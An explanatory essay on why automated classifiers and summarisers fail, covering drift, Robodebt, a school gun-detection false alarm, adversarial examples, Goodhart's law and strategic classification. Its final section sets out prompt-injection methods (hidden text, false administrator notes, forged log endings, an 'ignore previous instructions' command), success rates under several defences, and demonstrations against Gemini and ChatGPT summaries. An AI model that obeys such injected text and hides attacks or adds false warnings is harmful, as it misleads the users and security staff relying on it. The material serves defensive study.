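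Drift is much easier to notice when it causes false alarms than when it causes misses. If the benefits office issues a new payment card and thousands of customers write that their card is "dead", staff will soon notice the extra flags. But if new ways of describing distress cut the desk's recall from 95% to 80%, the number of people missed each day rises from 5 to 20, while the number of flagged messages falls only from 2,093 to 2,078. Staff would not notice that drop of less than 1% amid the normal variation between days.

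Retraining helps only if the new examples include what the model missed. When staff label only the messages the classifier flagged, the new data contain its false alarms but none of its misses. TSPA describes a related loop in which a model wrongly treats some kind of content as suspicious, reviewers see more of that content, and their labels make the model more confident in its mistake.

### Harm spread over many items

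A classifier can label every message correctly and still miss a harm that shows only when the messages are read together. Suppose one customer asks the desk about a food voucher, cancels an appointment a week later, and then asks how to close her account. Each message is routine, so a classifier that scores them one at a time clears all three. A caseworker who read them together might telephone her. The pattern can also span many customers. If forty people each report a payment two days late, each problem is minor, but together the reports may be evidence of a fault in the payment system.

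Records of AI failures have a similar gap. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. She notes that some harms, such as the harm to education from relying too much on AI, rarely appear as individual incidents. A count of incidents will therefore leave them out, however carefully people label each one.

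### Robodebt

A simple rule can mislead on a national scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11 and relied heavily on income averaging. According to ANU Reporter, this calculation spread a person's income over the financial year, then based the debt on the difference between that average and the income the person had reported while receiving payments.

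Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Compared with that average, she seems to have concealed $1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the averaging rule implies that she was overpaid $450 each time and owes $5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

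Her annual income and her reports are both correct. The mistake is comparing a yearly average with what she earned in a particular fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the method for the official inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that it effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for many people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

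Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. But people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or fallen, so the rule was least reliable for the people the government applied it to. A test on the whole working population would have made the rule look much better than it was.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls it "patently unreliable" as a way to determine entitlement without other evidence. A gap between averaged and reported income could be a good reason to ask someone for payslips, but it doesn't establish that they owe money.

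Whiteford warned of the problem in 2017, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, struck down the use of averaging in many cases. The scheme still continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People who appealed could get their own debts overturned, but the same calculation kept producing debts for others.

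Income averaging needs only addition and division, which fits Hoffmann's finding that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. Her evidence comes from incidents that journalists reported, so it can't establish how common each kind of failure is, but it includes many cases where simple, single-purpose systems caused harm.

### The Baltimore County alert

Baltimore County's schools, a separate district from the city's, use Omnilert software to search camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. When the software sends an alert, trained safety staff examine the image and either cancel the alert or notify the police. Principals and other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

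At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, the software produced an alert about Taki Allen, aged 16, who was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Accounts differ on what triggered the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other features of the image made it look like a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered the alert, The Baltimore Banner reports. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. If the inspector general is right, the software relied at least partly on a proxy, since people hold phones and snacks in much the same way.

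Omnilert's staff looked at the image first. The company said that the object closely resembled a gun and that its staff forwarded the image to the schools within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Between 7:05 and 7:06, two school safety officials and a member of the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it. They recognised the object as a bag of crisps, according to the complaint in a lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

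The police came because the principal acted on the original alert. She opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image on her phone. At 7:17 she contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The cancellation came as a separate text, and the principal told investigators she noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on the image could make a user overlook the cancellation. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode it, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

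She wrote in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*. Six minutes later, the first officer arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Her doubt had dropped out between the message and the report, much as qualifiers drop out of summaries. According to the complaint, officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun.

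The superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do. That is fair, because the software was designed to pass doubtful images to people, and the people responsible for judging them did so correctly within two minutes. But the district also had the alert sent to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. Any of them could act on it, so a cancellation worked only if all of them read it.

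False alerts were also routine. Lon Engel, the students' lawyer, said the county has 12 a day (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). With the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted, that would be about one per camera every 26 months. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to notify the police. The lawsuit counts the other 99% as false positives, which is a slight overstatement, because an alert about a security officer's holstered pistol would be correct and still need no response. According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%. Unless ratings that high are very unusual, 90% can't mean that nine in ten similar alerts show a gun.

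Allen's family believes that the software flagged him because he is Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race or gender and looks only at a moving object. But a model that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with one group, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin or clothing. A proper test would compare false alert rates for Black and white students in similar footage.

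Hoffmann lists errors by AI and failures of human oversight as separate causes of harm, and notes that they can occur together. Performance standards and testing can reduce the errors but don't fix failures of oversight. A more accurate detector would have sent fewer alerts to Kenwood's principal, but she could have missed the cancellation of the next false one in the same way. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. He also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. But if fewer people receive alerts, fewer can notice if the safety staff ever cancel one about a real gun.

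## Why can an attacker do more damage than a chance error?

The message desk's accidental misses depend on luck, but an attacker can look for wording that scores low, try again when it fails, and save what works for the message he most wants to get through. A successful attack is therefore likely to do more harm than a typical accident. Accidents may still do more harm in total because they are far more common.

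Security engineers treat chance errors and attacks as different problems. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) writes that reliable software has to work on "Murphy's computer", where random things go wrong. He describes the security engineer's task as "programming Satan's computer", a phrase he borrows from Anderson and Roger Needham.

### Random changes and chosen changes

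The simplest classifiers are linear, which means that they compute

score = w·x + b

Here x is a list of d numbers that describe the item, such as how often each of 10,000 words appears in a message. The list w holds a weight for each number, and b is a constant. The program multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the results and b. DWP's message tool does this before it turns the total into a probability.

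Suppose that x changes by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of that size in the most effective direction moves the score by r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, calculated the same way. A change in a random direction typically moves it by only r‖w‖/√d, because the effects of its parts mostly cancel out.

For example, if a classifier has 10,000 inputs that each have a weight of 1, ‖w‖ is 100. An attacker who raises every input by 0.01 makes a change of length 1 and raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, the change still has length 1, but the ups and downs nearly cancel and the score typically moves by about 1. To move the score by 100, random noise must be about 100 times larger than the attacker's change. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial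 perturbations*, proved that this gap grows with √d for linear classifiers in general.

An attacker rarely controls every input. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) covers the case where he can combine only m randomly chosen patterns of change, known as a random m-dimensional subspace, but can pick the best combination. The smallest change that flips the label is then about √(d/m) times as large as it would be with full control, where d is the number of inputs. If m is 1% of d, that factor is only ten. In the example above, someone who can alter 100 of the 10,000 inputs has to raise each by 1 to move the score by 100. That change has length 10, compared with 1 under full control.

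The researchers checked the formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. Even when m was 1% of d, the size of the changes needed was on average within 10% of the prediction. They also hid faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a picture. The picture looked the same to a person, but a classifier mislabelled it as a pineapple.

Random errors and attacks are closely connected. For a linear classifier, the error rate under random noise determines how far away the nearest error is. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give the example of a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers. If random changes of about size 5.54 cause a linear classifier to make an error 1% of the time, there must be an error at a distance of only 0.23, more than 20 times closer. Most of the image networks they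 tested came close to this prediction. An attacker may therefore only need to find the direction of the nearest ordinary error, rather than a special flaw.

### Curved boundaries and text

The boundary between two labels is flat for a linear classifier but usually curved for a neural network, and the √(d/m) result carries over only if the curve is gentle. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at its most curved point without crossing it. For an attacker with 1% of the dimensions, if this radius is at least about 500 times the smallest change that flips the label, the factor lies between roughly 9 and 15 with high probability, compared with almost exactly 10 for a flat boundary. They couldn't measure the curvature directly in real networks, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, which looked nearly flat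 except where several labels met.

For text, the geometry is only a guide to intuition. It explains how a few well-chosen words can do damage that a hundred typing errors don't, but we can't use it to work out how large the difference is. Nobody can add a fraction of a word to a message. Distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" changes the count of one word by one but may reverse the message, and a careful paraphrase keeps the meaning while changing nearly every count. Images have a milder version of this problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture by one pixel is a large change by the usual measures, though people would barely notice it.

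An attacker may have less power over text than the geometry implies, because his message usually has to make sense to somebody. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task in which they knew the right answer for every possible input. The classifier's ordinary errors lay mostly near the true boundary between the categories, where people also found the images hard to classify. When the researchers searched for errors on purpose, they found them almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. But when they allowed only changes that produced realistic images, these errors fell by 90%. The percentage may differ for text, but a fraudster whose email has to persuade an accountant certainly has fewer options than one who can send gibberish.

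In another respect, the formula understates the danger, because it assumes that the attacker's changes are random. An attacker can choose which words to alter, and if a few words largely determine the result, the attacker may only have to avoid those.

### Trying again

An attacker who can make 300 independent tries with an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance that every try fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A customer in danger usually writes only once, and she may never learn that the classifier cleared her message.

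Retries help this much only if they are independent. Sending the same message 300 times to a classifier that always gives it the same answer works no better than sending it once. Retrying at the same desk doesn't help either if the 1% means that one desk in a hundred always lets the message through and the other 99 never do. The attacker then has to change his target as well as his wording. The tool's owner can also limit the number of tries. If a platform bans an account after five failures, the chance of success is about 5% per account, and the attacker's main expense becomes opening new accounts.

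Some attackers need very few tries. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defended classifier of handwritten digits, which its designers had trained to withstand small changes to each pixel. They drew a line across each image at a random angle, and tried again if the classifier's label stayed the same. The median number of tries before an error was six, and the method required no knowledge of how the classifier worked. The line was easy to see, but people could still read the digit.

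An attacker may be able to fool a classifier without altering anything, by submitting ordinary items until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works against any tool with an error rate above zero. They found people doing it for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise had posted pictures that fooled the app, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

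### Choosing the item and reusing the trick

An attacker can do more damage than a chance error because he chooses what the system gets wrong. Suppose a spam filter misses 1% of unwanted emails. Most of the emails that get through by chance are advertisements, which each waste a few seconds of the reader's time. A thief who wants a company's money needs to get only one email through, to the person who approves payments, and he can spend weeks writing it.

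An attacker who finds wording that gets past a filter can use it again. If a thousand companies use the same filter, he can send it to all of them, so he has to do the difficult work only once. The same wording may even work on filters from other vendors. The researcher Ian Goodfellow argues that, for security, the important questions about an error include how easy it is to find, whether it is repeatable and whether other models share it.

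### Why average accuracy sets no limit

A vendor's accuracy figure is an average over ordinary items, but an attacker picks unusual ones. Suppose a filter misjudges every message that contains a certain odd phrase, and no others. If one ordinary message in a million contains the phrase, the filter's accuracy is 99.9999%. An attacker who puts the phrase in every message still defeats the filter every time.

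An attacker's success rate has a mathematical limit, but the limit is seldom useful. The success rate can't exceed the ordinary error rate multiplied by the largest factor by which he has made any kind of message more common. If he makes no kind of message more than twice as common, the error rate can at most double. But if a phrase that appears in one ordinary message in a million appears in all of his, the factor is a million and the limit is 100%.

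In an earlier experiment that Gilmer and colleagues describe, a model made fewer than one error per 100 million items on an artificial dataset, and an attacker could still reliably find errors. Even a perfect score on ordinary items doesn't show that a classifier is hard to fool. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard give the example of images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line, with a very slightly brighter background in the vertical ones. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels. It has learned a proxy, like the spam filter that recognised the format of an email address, and a barely visible change in brightness flips its label. An attacker has to alter the line visibly to fool a more flexible classifier that recognises the line's direction, but both classifiers get every ordinary image right, so a test on those images can't distinguish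 between them.

Ordinary accuracy is still somewhat relevant to security, though Goodfellow and his co-authors disagree about how much. His co-authors argue that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors are spread over more of the possible inputs, so a defence that adds ordinary errors deserves suspicion. Goodfellow replies that the number of possible inputs that cause errors is usually irrelevant, because some attacks reliably find errors in a region so thin that it has no volume, where random sampling would almost never land.

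### Goodhart's law

Economists met a version of this problem in the 1970s. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) reprints a paper he wrote for a 1975 conference in Sydney, about Britain's troubles with a new approach to monetary policy that began in 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the original as the first paper to mention what became known as Goodhart's law, that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody tries to use it as a means of control. McIntyre (2000) explains that this happens in finance because banks can easily invent new kinds of assets. If a central bank restricts one kind of money because it has tracked spending in the past, banks can supply another kind, and the old relationship breaks down.

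The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with this more general wording in 1997, following Keith Hoskin. A spam filter relies on a regularity, the link between certain words and spam. Once the filter blocks those words, spammers have a reason to stop using them.

The law covers more than attacks. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from its goal, and only one of them requires another person with different aims. For instance, if the desk's staff open only the hundred highest-scoring messages, some of those will be there because a chance error raised their scores, without any manipulation.

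Not every measure fails badly when it is optimized hard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme. Optimizing the measure further may merely stop helping, or it may do harm. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are fairly common, and an attacker looks for the largest ones.

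Goodhart later returned to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who know a prediction formula and can manipulate their own data at a cost. If all inputs are equally costly to change, people most heavily manipulate the inputs with the largest weights. When the cost rises with the square of the manipulation, doubling an input's weight doubles the manipulation and quadruples its effect on the prediction. The inputs that were most informative in the training data can therefore become the most distorted.

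The paper also shows that if the difficulty of manipulating data is known, is the same for everybody, and doesn't depend on a person's true data, everybody inflates the prediction by the same amount. The statistician can subtract that amount and recover the original accuracy. People still have to manipulate their data, because anyone who stopped would get an unfairly low prediction. A spam filter can't use such a simple correction, because most senders are honest, and a penalty large enough to cancel the spammers' tricks would also apply to honest senders.

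### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his input, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. Jury wants the label that fits Contestant's original input, while Contestant wants to be accepted. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his input only if the change would get him accepted and costs less than 2.

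For example, a school might want to use the number of books in an applicant's home to predict success, because studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school. But parents who learn this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Some invented numbers show how Jury can respond. Suppose the school wants families who started with more than 100 books, each extra book costs 0.04, and getting in is worth 2. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in, but not 50, because 50 would cost as much as getting in is worth. If the school accepts anyone with more than 100 books, families who started with only 52 can buy their way in. If it requires at least 150, a family with 101 books will buy the other 49, and a family with 100 won't. The school now accepts exactly the families it wanted, but those who started with between 101 and 149 books have to buy some they don't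 need.

The calculation works because the school knows what manipulation costs. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for a class of costs that includes the book example. They proved that, for costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some changes there would sacrifice much of what a spammer wants. If he posts a review to spread a link to harmful software, for instance, removing the link would defeat his purpose. The researchers' classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and they had only rough estimates of the costs.

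Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust alternative, because details of the classifier leak and outsiders can learn its rules by watching who gets accepted. The usual version of the game assumes that Contestant knows the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where he has to estimate it from examples. Most attackers are probably in that position, and every failed try gives them another example.

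### Harm per error and number of errors

Total harm is the number of errors multiplied by the average harm from each. An attacker mainly raises the average, by making errors more likely to fall on items of great consequence. He doesn't necessarily raise the maximum, because an accident can also hit the worst possible item. For example, a message that the desk misses by chance may come from someone who dies that night, and no attack could make that miss worse.

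There seems to be no reliable count of the total harm from accidents and from attacks, so we can compare them only through arithmetic and individual cases. The desk misses five serious messages a day by accident, or 1,825 a year. If attackers got 20 messages past it in a year, each would have to do more than 91 times as much harm as the average accidental miss for attacks to cause more harm overall. That is hard to imagine, because the accidental misses already involve people in danger. At the company with the spam filter, one attack can do more harm than many accidents. A thousand stray advertisements, at 20 seconds each, waste less than six hours of staff time, and one fraudulent invoice can cost far more.

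Attacks also take effort, so an attacker will generally choose the easiest method that works. Researchers have shown that specially designed stickers can make a classifier misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning. They searched for a real product that an attacker would need to fool with changes nobody could see, and found no compelling example. More people can carry out crude attacks, but these often resemble accidents that a good system has to handle anyway. For example, wind can blow a stop sign over, so a self-driving car already needs a safe way to deal with a missing one.

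The value of a defence can depend on how common attacks are. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an ordinary image classifier and a defended one that was more accurate under attack but less accurate on normal images. The defended classifier made fewer errors overall only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error under attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point would fall to about 0.8%. The figures apply only to those classifiers and that kind of attack, but the same trade-off arises for any defence that reduces accuracy on normal inputs.

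Accidents can also have some of the features that make attacks dangerous. Nobody set out to fool Robodebt, but it applied one faulty calculation to more than 400,000 people, repeating the same error for everyone under that rule. The average unlawful debt was at most about $4,300, so the total was large mainly because so many people received one. But a faulty calculation stops producing debts once the government abandons it, whereas an attacker whose trick stops working can look for another.

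Accidents are therefore likely to do more harm where a tool handles many items, each mistake matters about equally, and few people gain by fooling it. A desk that looks for customers in danger mostly fits this description. Attacks are likely to do more harm where one item can cause a large loss, repeated attempts take little effort, and the same trick works on many targets, as with fraudulent payments or malicious software. The balance can also change quickly. If someone who had been getting 20 messages a year past the desk wrote a program to send 500 a day in the same wording, and each miss did as much harm as an accidental one, the attack would have done more harm by the fourth day than a year of accidents.

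## How are automated summaries manipulated?

A sender can exploit a summariser's ordinary weaknesses, for instance by mentioning a product's fault only in the last line of a long description, where a summary may miss it. Language models also take instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can put his own instructions into text that somebody else will ask the model to summarise, which is called prompt injection. He can also plant a falsehood, without any instructions, on a page where the model looks for facts. Most of the evidence for prompt injection in summaries comes from demonstrations, but criminals are already planting false phone numbers that AI tools pass on to airline customers.

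### Instructions and text in one stream

When a caseworker at the message desk clicks "summarise", the software joins the developer's instructions to the customer's message, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Markers usually show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the message. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model learns this priority from examples and doesn't always apply it. If the customer's message contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. DWP's message tool can't follow instructions in a message, because the words can only change the message's score.

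Suppose a fraudster writes to a benefits office in another customer's name and asks for her benefit to be paid into his bank account. He adds a line telling the summariser to report that staff have already checked her identity. If the model follows it, the caseworker may skip the phone call that would have exposed him. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is in the text the model is summarising, and the person using the model never sees or types it.

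A fraudster can hide an instruction to the model from people by making the text white or setting its font size to zero. On a web page, he can put it in code that browsers don't display. Hiding the instruction makes people less likely to notice it, but doesn't make the model more likely to follow it. To get the model to follow it, he can claim authority, for example by signing as an administrator. He can also imitate the system's own formatting by forging the marker that ends the message being summarized, then adding what looks like a finished summary.

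The fraudster can also plant a falsehood without using any of these tricks. If he states that he rang yesterday and passed the identity check, an accurate summary will repeat the claim, and a filter that looks for instructions would not catch it.

### A test on security logs

Some security teams use language models to sort and summarise logs of events such as web page visits and sign-in attempts. An intruder controls part of what these logs contain, because they record the username he tries and the web address he requests. He can therefore put instructions to the model in the same entry that records his break-in.

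Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often text injected into logs misleads a language model. For each condition, they generated 200 synthetic log entries and added injected text to the 120 that recorded attacks, such as password guessing. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. They counted an injection as successful if the model labelled the attack benign or advised against acting on it. They counted a summary as corrupted if it followed the injected instruction, left out the attack or concluded that the activity was benign.

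They tested every injection under four defence settings:

- **No defence:** the model received the log as plain text with a one-line description of its role.
- **Labelled fields:** tags marked each field of the log, and the instructions said that the contents were untrusted data.
- **Keyword filter:** the fields had the same labels, and a program also removed phrases that looked like injected instructions.
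- **Fixed answers:** the fields had labels but no filter, and the model's output had to fit a set form, such as one of three ready-written sentences.

Most of the successful injections were of two kinds. Some claimed false authority, for example with a note supposedly from the head of security. Others imitated formatting, for example with a forged end to the log followed by a verdict. The table shows how often each kind succeeded.

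| | No defence | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority: labels | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority: summaries | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority: recommendations | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated formatting: labels | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated formatting: summaries | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated formatting: recommendations | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

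With no defence, imitated formatting corrupted 96% of summaries but only 17% of labels. To corrupt a label, an attacker has to make the model answer "benign". To corrupt a summary, the attacker may need to influence only one of many smaller choices, such as which evidence to mention or how firmly to describe it. Little of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted more kinds of failure in summaries than in labels. Less than 8% of the time, injections softened a label without making it benign, so counting those cases would raise the figure for labels to at most about 25%.

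Across the four kinds of attack that Pandey and Bhujang tried, summaries were easier targets than labels on average. False authority, however, was more effective against labels (68%) than summaries (49%), perhaps because the forged notes specified the label to give.

A security team that searched for summaries labeling an event benign would have missed most of the corrupted ones. About 115 of the 120 undefended summaries that faced imitated formatting were corrupted, but the researchers recorded no explicit benign label in any of them. The corrupted summaries instead left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. The count of zero may be slightly too low, because the one corrupted summary printed in the paper says that the entry "has been classified as benign". A search for the word itself might therefore find some.

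The model's ordinary omissions can't explain these results. Pandey and Bhujang also tried an instruction made to look like encoded text, which failed in every condition. Even with no defence, none of the 120 summaries produced with that injection counted as corrupted, so the model could report the attacks when no effective injection interfered.

A direct command to ignore previous instructions never got an attack labelled benign, with or without a defence. The researchers' simulator, based on earlier studies, had predicted that this command would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier. It also predicted a 95% success rate for imitated formatting in undefended summaries, which was almost exactly right. The usefulness of results from older models can therefore vary greatly between attacks.

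Averaged over all the attacks and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. But that average includes two attacks that rarely or never worked, and an attacker can choose a more effective one. Imitated formatting still corrupted 38% of summaries under fixed answers. Fixed answers also did worse than labelled fields alone at stopping false authority from changing labels. The researchers suggest that limiting the choice of answers let the forged note tip more decisions towards "benign", but they didn't test this explanation separately.

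In practice, an attacker's chance of hiding a break-in would depend heavily on whether the tool summarises log entries separately or together. Pandey and Bhujang's model read one entry at a time. If a break-in leaves ten entries, and each injection has an independent 38% chance of corrupting its summary, the chance that all ten succeed is about 1 in 16,000. But if the model summarises the ten entries together, one forged ending might hide the whole break-in. Real logs also contain cut-off text and other irregularities that could help or hinder an attacker. An attacker might also revise the injection after seeing how the model responds.

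The percentages apply only to GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has long since surpassed. Newer models may resist false authority as well as GPT-4o mini resisted the blunt command, or they may have other weaknesses. Demonstrations against Gemini and ChatGPT reveal more about widely used products, but they show only that an attack can work, not how often it does.

### Text that only the model reads

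In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built about 140 pairs of web pages, including news articles, product listings and reviews. Each pair had a clean version and one with a hidden instruction. They asked two models to summarise the pages and checked by hand whether each summary showed the instruction's influence. Meta's Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 altered pages (29%), and Google's Gemma 9B IT on 22 (16%).

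The researchers tried eight hiding places, but only four produced successful attacks: the page description in a web page's code, programmers' comments, fully transparent text and hidden scripts. The other four, including the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors, failed with both models.

These rates measure how often the models followed an instruction, not how often they would deceive a reader. In the paper's example, hidden text told the model to write like a pirate, and it did. Anyone would notice something was wrong with that summary. A model that follows this instruction might also follow one to omit a complaint, but the example doesn't show how often it would.

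Verma and Yadav also used a program to score how similar in meaning the two summaries in each pair were, where 1 means the same meaning. The average was about 0.70 for both models, even though Llama followed the injected instructions almost twice as often as Gemma. Much of the difference between the summaries therefore probably had causes other than the injections, although Verma and Yadav interpret it as an effect of them.

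Each model received the full code of the page as well as the visible text. Comments and page descriptions appear only in the code, so giving a summariser only the visible text would exclude them. Transparent text is harder to exclude, because software that extracts the words from a page may treat it as visible.

### False warnings in trusted summaries

An attacker may want to add something to a summary, such as a warning that tells the reader to contact him. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration against Google's email summaries. An anonymous researcher submitted it to 0DIN, where Figueroa works, which collects reports of flaws in AI systems. The researcher hid an instruction in an email in white, size-zero text and presented it as coming from an administrator. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning that the recipient's password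 had been compromised, with a phone number to call.

The email contained no link or attachment for a spam filter to find. The recipient also saw the warning in Google's interface, where it looked more trustworthy than it would have in a stranger's email. Figueroa thinks the claim to be an administrator made Gemini give the instruction priority. That fits Pandey and Bhujang's results for false authority, but Figueroa doesn't report what happened without the claim.

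According to Figueroa, the technique still worked even though Google had published countermeasures after similar reports in 2024. *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* (Johnivan, 2025) lists Google's safeguards, which include models that detect malicious instructions, reminders to Gemini to keep to the user's task, and requests for the user's confirmation in some cases. Google also blocks suspicious links and outside images, but this wouldn't stop a warning that needs only a phone number. Some of the safeguards were not yet fully in place, and Google promised more in the following months. Neither Google nor 0DIN knew of any verified use of the attack on real users.

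*ChatGPhish* (Ahmeti, 2026) showed how an attacker could use a web page to put a false security alert into ChatGPT's answer. Ahmeti, of Permiso Security, added instructions to a page describing a software project, opened it in Firefox, and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary but added a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link that an attacker could point to their own site.

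The attack depended on the model following an instruction in the page, and on ChatGPT's website then displaying the attacker's links and images as part of the answer without showing where they came from. In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti says the issue was "not fundamentally a model problem". He argues that even if nobody can stop a model from repeating an attacker's text, the software around it can avoid presenting that text as its own.

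The website also loaded images automatically, so the attacker's server could learn the reader's internet address as soon as the answer appeared. An image could even contain a QR code that led the reader to open a harmful site on a phone, without the protections on a work computer. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, had already described how an image in an answer could send data from a chat to an outside server, and noted that OpenAI began to address the problem that December.

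Ahmeti reported his finding to OpenAI in April 2026, according to Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026). OpenAI first replied that it couldn't reproduce the behaviour, then marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one. Ahmeti asked how the two reports differed but received no answer. The flaw was still there when he published on 29 May. The technology news site The Register reproduced it the same day, according to the software company CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026).

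Other products have had similar flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in March Permiso influenced the email summaries in Microsoft's Copilot. In BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in AI agent, hidden instructions in an article could produce a summary that tricked the user into approving an authorisation request. Its developers have since fixed that flaw.

In all these cases, researchers wrote the emails and pages themselves. The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that criminals don't use the method. Someone who loses money after calling a false number may blame the person who answered and never look for hidden text in the email. If an injection makes a summary leave something out, the reader may not know there is anything to report.

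### Planted falsehoods

When a chatbot searches the web, software adds pages written by strangers to the model's input, and the model summarises them. An attacker can therefore influence the answer by publishing a false statement that the search is likely to find. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, such a statement would count as supported because the cited page contains it.

In September 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported on a campaign to plant false customer-service numbers for 374 well-known brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Israeli researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz found thousands of new posts a day on university and government websites and on social media. The scammers put emojis and unusual characters in the phone numbers to get them past filters, but AI tools could still read them. The scammers also published the same number in many places,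 which made it look as though several sources agreed.

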